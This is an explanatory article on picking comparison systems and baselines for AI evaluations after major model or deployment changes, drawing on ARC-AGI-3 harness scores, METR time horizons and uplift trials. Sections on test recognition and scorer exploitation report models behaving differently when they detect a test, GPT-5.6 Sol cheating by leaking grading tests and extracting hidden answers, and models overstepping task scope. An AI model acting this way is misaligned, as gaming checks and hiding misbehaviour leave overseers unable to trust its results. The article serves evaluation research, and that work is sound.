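# Choosing comparison systems for AI evaluations after a major change in the model or its deployment

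## What a comparison system does and how a major change can invalidate it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The result is usually a number, such as a score on a set of puzzles or a count of incidents per thousand tasks, and it means little alone. To interpret an assistant's score of 63%, a reader needs to know what an older assistant, a rival product or an ordinary person scores on the same test. Evaluators call the source of this second number a comparator. When a system's abilities, tools or use change a great deal, the older results may come from conditions that no longer resemble the new ones. If so, the gap between two scores no longer measures the difference between two systems.

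OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 is a clear case. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games. On launch day the foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

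Both scores belong to the same model. The main difference was the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits a model runs with during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

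OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why this matters by examining the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again at each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI sells the interface it was recommending, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also support its finding.

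The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came at the "max" setting and the 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize published the whole grid:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
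| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap between the two harnesses runs from 36 to 80 points depending on the effort setting, so an evaluator can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount. Effort changes the score a lot on one harness and hardly at all on the other. Some of this pattern may be noise. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from "low" scoring below "none".

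ARC Prize's policy also caps a run at $10,000, while every Astra run in the grid cost more than $17,000, so the budget behind any older score should be checked too.

The comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which the news site had repeated in its own launch coverage. Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, while Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. To use the 99.9%, an evaluator would need a score for Sol on the Provider Adapter harness and the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is close to what is needed, but it comes from the public games, and the official leaderboard uses a semi-private set that differs in difficulty. An evaluator can't reliably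 adjust for that difference, because ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private games, but Sol scored lower on them.

Both harnesses are valid, for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under one neutral interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. OpenAI argues for testing with those features because ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use them. The argument for a bare harness is that people can build their own intelligence into an elaborate one. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in reached 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, five months before Astra.

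### The terms

A model is the trained network itself, but an evaluator always tests more than the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of what is tested into two parts. Identity conditions specify the system by its name, its version and whether it has been fine-tuned. The operational context covers the rest, including how the evaluator accesses the system, the settings, the tools and the computation budget. The harness is part of this context, as is elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by trying better prompts or allowing more reasoning.

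Safeguards are the measures that stop a system from doing harm it could otherwise do, such as filters, monitors, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Deployment conditions are the circumstances of real use: who the users are, what work they give the system, and how closely they supervise it. Tests vary in how well they reproduce these conditions.

A comparator is what the evaluated system is compared with. It may be a system, a person or a condition, such as office work without any AI. A reference set is the group of comparators whose results an evaluator uses to interpret a new result. A baseline is a comparator's measured level of performance, behaviour or risk, from which the evaluator calculates differences.

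Defining a "human baseline" involves choices. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level of each game, counting only players who completed that level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. This is consistent with the finding that humans can solve 100% of the games, because that finding is about how many of the games humans can solve, not the average tester's score.

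Risk assessments use an even wider range of baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk a system adds relative to a stated baseline, but do not agree on which baseline to use. Some use human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The same system can look alarming or harmless depending on the baseline a company picks.

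The last term, exposure, is the amount and kind of opportunity a system had to fail, such as tasks, actions or hours under stated conditions. Ten incidents make a different record depending on whether they occurred in a hundred hours or a million, and whether the system was closely supervised or not supervised at all.

### Six changes that can arrive together

Evaluators usually want to measure ability, and a change in ability alone leaves a comparison sound. It can still make the test less useful. On the Provider Adapter harness, all of Astra's scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. Greater ability also creates failures that the old record could not contain, because a model that gives up after ten minutes never reaches a mistake that occurs three hours into a job.

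A change of harness or elicitation produces a gain or loss that looks like a change in ability. It can affect the comparator's score as easily as the new system's. TNW relays a finding by *Fortune* that Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5% in OpenAI's launch post after publication. The higher figure reflects a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy. Companies also ship a model and a harness together. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, claims 1.9 times faster task completion on a web-browsing benchmark, but this figure combines the new model with an updated Codex harness, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

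Tools and permissions determine what a system can access and what it is allowed to do there. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had Astra stand bottles upright with robot arms. New control tools let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a new AI response for each one. Successes rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no upgrade to the model. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but the time saving is large. New permissions also matter when comparing risk, because a system without email access cannot send a damaging email.

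If safeguards differ between two systems, the comparison measures the safeguards along with the models. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk (before mitigations) from residual risk (after them), and comparing one system's inherent risk with another's residual risk cannot show which model is riskier. In its launch post, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task oversteps its intended scope. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and Astra 0%. OpenAI attaches the condition to Sol's figure and does not say in the post whether it also held for Astra, so the gap may reflect a difference in safeguards.

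A change in users or their tasks can also invalidate a comparison. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test in which the model Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game environment it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An average over the two would depend almost entirely on how often each came up. Any incident rate in real use also depends on the mix of tasks. If the mix shifts towards riskier tasks, the overall rate rises even when the rate for each kind of task stays the same. Evaluators do not control that mix, and users plausibly bring harder work to a system they have come to trust.

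Finally, the test itself can change, through new questions, new scoring rules or a new definition of what counts as an incident. Sometimes two systems are scored on different items from what is nominally the same test. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a case from November. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those tasks make up 7% of the test, which is not negligible when the gap is 5.5 points. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

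### An assistant that moves from short tasks to long ones

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company offers an AI assistant for office work. At first, people use it mostly for short jobs, such as reformatting a table or drafting a reply, and a person watches and approves each step. The company then releases a version with a newer model and a new harness, gives it access to shared files and email, and lets it work for hours without approval.

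In the quarter before the release, users give the assistant 10,000 tasks, 10% of which are long and unsupervised. In the quarter after the release, they give it another 10,000, 80% of which are long and unsupervised. The company counts an incident whenever the assistant completes an action the user had not authorised. It records 20 incidents in the earlier quarter and 90 in the later one, so the rate rises from 2 to 9 per 1,000 tasks.

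Chance is an unlikely cause of a rise that large, unless many of the incidents share one origin. But the raw rate cannot tell these explanations apart:

- The new model oversteps its instructions more often than the old one did on work of the same kind.
- Long unsupervised tasks always produced more incidents, and there are now eight times as many of them.
- A long task contains more actions, so each task offers more chances to go wrong even if the rate per action has not moved.
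- The assistant makes the same slips as before, but nobody is there to stop them before they become incidents.
- Access to files and email makes possible some incidents that the old version had no means of causing.
- The new harness drops the user's instructions partway through a long job, and the model would have followed them had they stayed in view.
- The company loosened a filter when it removed the approval step.
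- Users give the new version vaguer or riskier work than they gave the old one.
- Automatic logging now catches incidents that used to go unreported.

Several of these can be true at once, and they can have opposite effects. The new model might be more careful than the old one on every kind of task while the overall rate still rises. The model would have improved, but the people affected would still face 90 incidents instead of 20. Whether the model got worse and whether the deployment got riskier are separate questions, and they need different comparison systems.

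The evaluator therefore first has to decide whether the old reference set still applies. If it does not, the evaluator chooses comparators that fit the question, tests whether each one qualifies as a reference, and matches them with the new system on exposure to similar conditions. If the test has changed too, the evaluator also links old results to the new scale, usually through systems tested on both versions. The new baseline then needs enough evidence to support a decision. After that, the evaluator has to guard against small increases that are each acceptable compared with the previous release but can add up to a large one.

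## Deciding whether the old reference set still applies

An evaluator can keep using the old reference set and its recorded results, use the set with adjustments, or replace it. Adjustments include rerunning the old comparators under the new conditions, rescoring their old runs, and using them only for some kinds of task.

To decide whether the old reference set still applies, the evaluator judges how much the system and its use have changed, then checks whether the test still measures the old and new systems in the same way. Both steps are necessary because a test can stop working even if the deployment hasn't changed, and can still work after a big change in deployment.

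### Judging the change

Railway companies in the EU have had to make a similar judgement for years. Article 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lists six criteria for deciding whether a change that affects safety is "significant": failure consequence, novelty, complexity, monitoring, reversibility and additionality. Whoever proposes the change applies these criteria using expert judgement and records the reasons. A significant change requires a full risk assessment, which an independent body then checks. For any other change, the record is enough.

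The Regulation covers safety and doesn't address test scores, so applying it to AI comparisons is an analogy. Still, a change that requires a new risk assessment has usually also altered the conditions that produced the old incident record. The hypothetical office assistant shows how the criteria work.

Failure consequence means the credible worst case, allowing for any barriers outside the system. With the old version, the worst case was a bad draft, which the person approving each step would probably have caught. The new version can email a confidential file to the wrong client, and the company has removed the approver. Novelty covers what is new to the organisation as well as to the industry. Plenty of companies run assistants for hours at a time, but this one never has. On complexity, the company changed the model, the harness, the permissions and the supervision in one release, which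 makes a new failure hard to trace to any one change.

Monitoring counts against a change if the company can't watch the system in use and step in when needed. The new automatic logs record more than the old approval step did, but they don't let the company stop an email before it is sent. The assistant does well only on reversibility, because the company can restore the old version in a day if it kept the old model and harness. Sent emails can't be undone, but that belongs under failure consequence. Keeping the old version also lets the evaluator run it again as a comparator.

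Under additionality, recent changes that the company judged insignificant at the time also count. Suppose that over the past year it doubled the number of steps the assistant may take, added web search and moved to a slightly newer model. Article 4 requires the company to count all three again when it judges the new release. A reference set from before those changes was therefore already somewhat out of date.

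Five of the six criteria point towards a significant change, so this case is clear. Careful assessors could disagree about a closer one, because the Regulation doesn't weight the criteria or set a pass mark.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a different approach and names particular events. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 commits them to updating the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. It gives five examples:

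- A condition has come about that the developer had named in advance as one that would end the justification.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what it can access and do) have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into other systems.
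- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Earlier tests have turned out to be a poor guide to behaviour outside the test, or much better test methods have appeared.

The office assistant meets at least the conditions on tools and on changed use. If a deliberate change triggers the update, Measure 7.6 also requires the developer to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The company in the example released the change first and learned of its problem from a quarter's worth of incidents.

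Better test methods can make a reference set obsolete even if the system hasn't changed. The practice most worth copying, though, is listing in advance the conditions under which a set stops applying. For example, an evaluator could write down, before seeing any results, that the old set stops applying once more than 30% of tasks run unsupervised (an invented threshold). That makes it much harder to keep or drop the set based on how good it makes the new system look.

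The way people use a model can change without a new release, which makes the change easy to miss. OpenAI has reported that its coding agents now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate, because the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models. If a team went from an even split between those two jobs to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, its overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

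### Developers' own triggers

AI companies have their own rules about when to reassess a model, and some of these rules are changing. OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, in April 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

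OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews triggered by changes in access. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to outside users. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so even an unchanged model gets a new review when more people can use it. Reviews at those two points alone would miss changes after release, such as customers gradually giving the model longer tasks.

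New evidence can also prompt a reassessment. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *Path to Astra* explains that, after further evaluations, the company concluded that it did.

Whether a policy's threshold has been crossed can depend partly on which models are in the reference set, as shown by the dispute over the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI development in Anthropic's policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who takes this to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Thezvi adds that someone looking only at released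 models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but unreleased internal models rule out that interpretation.

### Checking the measurement

The first sign of trouble is a score near the top of the scale. METR's time horizon is a good place to see this, because it is a widely used measure that has nearly run out of room. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In its simplest form the curve is

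$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *β* sets how steeply success falls off with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

If a model passes nearly everything, only a few of the longest tasks determine its time horizon, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. With an interval that wide, evaluators can't distinguish a comparator from a model whose horizon is several times longer.

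An evaluator can test for a ceiling by counting the items that both systems nearly always pass, which are almost useless for measuring the difference between them, and then repeating the analysis with another reasonable method. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of method as models passed more of the tasks in its suite. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less, which changed the gap between them.

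The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The result is informative about today's models, but a task that every model fails can't be used to rank them.

#### Items that change places

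A test with plenty of room for higher scores can still measure two generations of models differently. The comparison needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest statistical model of a test, the log-odds of passing an item, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. A more able system's log-odds should then be higher by the same amount on every item, and the items should stay in the same order of difficulty.

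Here are invented results for the office assistant:

| Task | Old version passes | New version passes | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a table | 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.3 |
| Draft a reply | 80% | 94% | 14 | 1.4 |
| Summarise a long contract | 60% | 70% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Reconcile two ledgers | 40% | 85% | 45 | 2.1 |

The gains on tables and replies fit a single improvement in ability, but the gain on the ledger task doesn't, because that task used to be the hardest of the four and is now easier than the contract. The average score rises by 19 points, but only by about 10 without the ledgers. If the new harness includes a spreadsheet tool, much of the gain may come from that tool. The evaluator can check by giving the old model the same tool.

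Items can change order by chance, so the evaluator should first check how much the order changes between two batches of runs of the same system. Two items may also swap places without any fault in the test if one separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply than the other. The evaluator should therefore examine a swapped item before discarding it.

In real evaluations, a few items can greatly affect the results. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0% success rate on METR tasks lasting two to four hours may reflect just six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests, a field in which AI companies were being careful at the time. That explanation is a guess, but six samples are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. A model with a 30% chance on each would fail all six about 12% of the time, if the attempts were independent. METR (2026) reports that when it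 changed its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Comparisons between people and models have a related problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. He found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show where the relationship between human time and AI difficulty breaks down.

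#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does in real use. Under the European Commission's code, underperforming after detecting an evaluation counts as a form of deception. Recognising tests becomes a problem for a comparison when one system does it more often than the other.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, discusses a recent case from OpenAI's safety documentation. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

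A calculation with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose that both versions overstep their instructions in 4% of test runs, and that neither ever does so when it recognises the test. If the old version recognises 10% of tests, it oversteps in 4.4% of the rest (4 ÷ 0.9). If the new version recognises 60%, it oversteps in 10% of the rest (4 ÷ 0.4). The two versions would have the same test score, even though the new one oversteps more than twice as often when it doesn't recognise the test. This difference arises only if recognising the test changes how a model behaves.

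The evaluator can check whether the old reference set still applies by running both systems on the same tasks in two forms, one that states it is a test and one with the obvious clues removed. If the new system's behaviour changes much more between the two forms than the old one's, the original comparison is unreliable. This check fails if a model recognises both forms as tests, because it will then behave the same way in both. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test doesn't solve this, because models can recognise a test without writing that down. Thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra has already done so. Records from real use are the best remaining check, but they are only available after deployment.

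In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found the openness somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to catch the misbehaviour. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Astra's 0% on OpenAI's test of overstepping scope is therefore harder to interpret. Astra may be much better behaved than Sol, but the score alone can't rule out that it recognised the test.

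#### Models that exploit the scorer

The same METR evaluation shows that a scoring rule can matter a lot. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

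METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and METR calculated a time horizon for each:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule for scoring cheating, Sol would be far ahead of Opus. A comparison between the models would therefore mostly reflect how METR treats cheating rather than which model is more capable.

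None of the rules is obviously correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

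To check the comparison, the evaluator can score both systems' runs under every defensible scoring rule. If the order of the two systems stays the same, the comparison still holds. If it changes, the evaluator should report all the results and not rank the systems on that test.

### Reaching a decision

Keeping the set makes sense when the change is small and the test passes these checks. METR made a similar decision about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that incremental successors to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, and it applied that conclusion to the new model because it found no risk-critical changes in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives. It also measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. The EU code similarly does not require developers to repeat parts of an earlier assessment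 that are still appropriate.

Adjusting the old reference set is right when the evaluator can identify the fault and correct it for every system in the comparison. Sometimes the correction is to make a narrower claim. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, the old models still work as comparators for the rate of progress, but not for a claim that a model can do twelve-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the doubling time is biased because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

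Evaluators need to replace the old reference set when no available correction makes the systems comparable. The old model may no longer run, the old logs may lack the information needed to apply the new definition of an incident, or the test may be too easy. METR's November update dealt with the last problem by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

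Evaluators can err by keeping a comparator that no longer applies or by dropping one that still does. In the first case, they get a gap that looks precise but means little. Signs of this include a gap that grows, shrinks or reverses with each reasonable change of method, failures in the new system that the comparator could not have had, and test results that hold steady while complaints from real use climb. The error can also count against the new system. The company with the office assistant might see the incident rate rise and withdraw a model that is more careful than the old one.

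Discarding a usable comparator is harder to notice, because the company no longer has an earlier result to check the new one against. If it scraps its old record and starts again at 9 incidents per 1,000 tasks, a rate of 8 next quarter will look like an improvement. Warning signs include a history that restarts at every release, a new set with so few cases that almost any result fits it, and a decision to replace the old set that came just after an unfavourable comparison. The company can test this directly by running the old comparator under the new conditions. If the results can still be used to answer the question, the company discarded the comparator too soon.

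For the office assistant, the decision depends on the kind of task. On short supervised work, the company can keep the old version as a comparator, with adjustments, because the test still leaves room for scores to improve and people still give the assistant such work. It has to apply the new incident detection to the old logs first, or the improved detection will make the new version's behaviour look worse by comparison. On long unsupervised work, the old record covers only 1,000 tasks, all of them without access to email or shared files, so it can't serve as the reference for the new deployment. The old model might still be a usable comparator for this work if the company can run it in the new harness with the new tools.

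## Choosing the comparator that answers the question

The company with the office assistant needs a comparator for long unsupervised work. It could run the old model on the same tasks, take away the new tools, test a rival's assistant or pay office workers to do the jobs. To choose, it should start by identifying the decision that the comparison has to inform.

The right comparator is whatever would be used if the decision went the other way. If the company is deciding whether to withdraw the release, the alternative is the old version, with a person approving each step. If it is deciding whether to remove access to email, the alternative is the new version without email. A customer deciding whether to give the assistant a clerk's work should compare the assistant with the clerk.

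Evaluators can easily pick an alternative that would never exist. If the company withdrew the release, its customers would still have long jobs to do. Some would do them by hand and others would buy a rival's assistant, and both employees and rival assistants sometimes send a file to the wrong client. The 20 incidents from the quarter before the release don't include anything that went wrong in work done without the assistant, so they are a poor guide to what would happen after a withdrawal.

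The same reasoning applies to misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI adds. Their model, which they have tested mostly on cyberattacks, multiplies four factors:

$$\text{risk} = N \times A \times p \times D$$

The yearly risk is *N* × *A* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from each success. AI can change any of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 12% and leads 50% more people to try. The risk then grows by a factor of 1.8 (1.2 × 1.5). An experiment that gives volunteers the same task with and without AI would detect only the increase in the chance of success,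 because the researchers decide how many people try.

### Seven comparators and their weaknesses

| Comparator | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor in the new harness | How much of the difference comes from the new model? | The harness may suit the new model better and make the old one look worse than it is |
| New model without its new tools | How much do the tools add? | A model trained to use the tools may do unusually badly without them |
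| New version without safeguards | What could someone do with the model after getting past the safeguards? | Ordinary users may never have access to this version |
| Competitor's model | What would customers or attackers use instead? | Outsiders may not know how to get the best from it, and its maker can change it without notice |
| Skilled humans | Does the system do the work as well as the people who do it now? | The result depends on who takes part and on their time, tools and motivation |
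| People without AI | What does AI add to what people can already do? | Fewer and fewer people work this way |
| Forecast from the earlier trend | Is the change larger than expected? | The conditions behind the trend may no longer hold |

Comparing a release with its predecessor and comparing it with the version without tools can lead to opposite conclusions. The invented test results below show the office assistant's incidents per 1,000 long tasks. All four versions run in the new harness with nobody approving their steps.

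| | Without email and shared files | With email and shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 14 |
| New model | 5 | 10 |

The new model causes 4 fewer incidents than the old one when both have the tools, and giving the new model the tools adds 5. Changing the model and the tools together raises the rate from 8 to 10, so an evaluator who compared only the two models with tools would call the release an improvement even though customers had more incidents. The separate effects (4 fewer and 5 more) don't add up to the total (2 more) because the new model's advantage is larger with the tools than without them. The evaluator needs all four results to explain the whole change, but the company needs only the new model's rates with and without the tools (10 and 5) to decide whether to remove email and shared files.

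Some evaluations need comparators both with and without safeguards. One example is the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To measure capability, CAISI turned off the US comparators' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. To test safeguards, it used the US models as the public gets them. It added no system-level safeguards to GLM-5.2, because someone running the model on their own machine wouldn't have them.

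An outsider can easily underestimate another company's model. In CAISI's maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

### Skilled humans and people without AI

Evaluators often can't reuse a human baseline, even though it looks more permanent than a model's score. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. They also published a checklist of what researchers should report.

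Poor documentation does the most harm after a major change, when an evaluator has to decide whether an old human score still applies. In the office assistant's baseline, clerks who could ask a colleague about an unclear instruction would probably take fewer unauthorised actions than clerks who had to guess. If nobody recorded whether the clerks could ask, the evaluator can't tell which kind of clerk the assistant is being compared with.

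For questions about misuse, the comparator is usually a person with no special skills and no AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

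Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to a more than twofold rise. Other results were better in the group with models. It had a higher success rate in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a modest one.

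The trial needed its internet-only group because predictions of that group's performance were far off. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the group would complete the core tasks. A survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%. An evaluator who had tested only the group with models, and compared its 5.2% with either prediction, would have concluded that AI cut people's chances of success by more than half. In cell culture, novices with only the internet did much better than expected, so an evaluator relying on the expectation would have made the opposite error and credited AI with some of the participants' own ability.

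Both sides of this comparison go out of date. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, so that group used an internet that ordinary people no longer see. The other group's models changed during the trial, since participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

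Reusing the 6.6% would save an evaluator with a newer model eight weeks of laboratory work, but that figure represents only five people, and its 95% interval is roughly 3% to 15%. Today's novices may also be better at using AI. If a company is deciding whether to release one more model, the alternative is the internet plus every model already available. However, measuring only against that baseline lets small increases add up from one release to the next.

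#### When people won't work without AI

METR has had trouble finding people for the no-AI side of a comparison. Its first study of programmers' productivity enlisted 16 developers, according to Fortune. The developers proposed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. They expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

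METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the 10 developers who had returned from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Taken at face value, the two studies suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to perhaps speeding them up a little.

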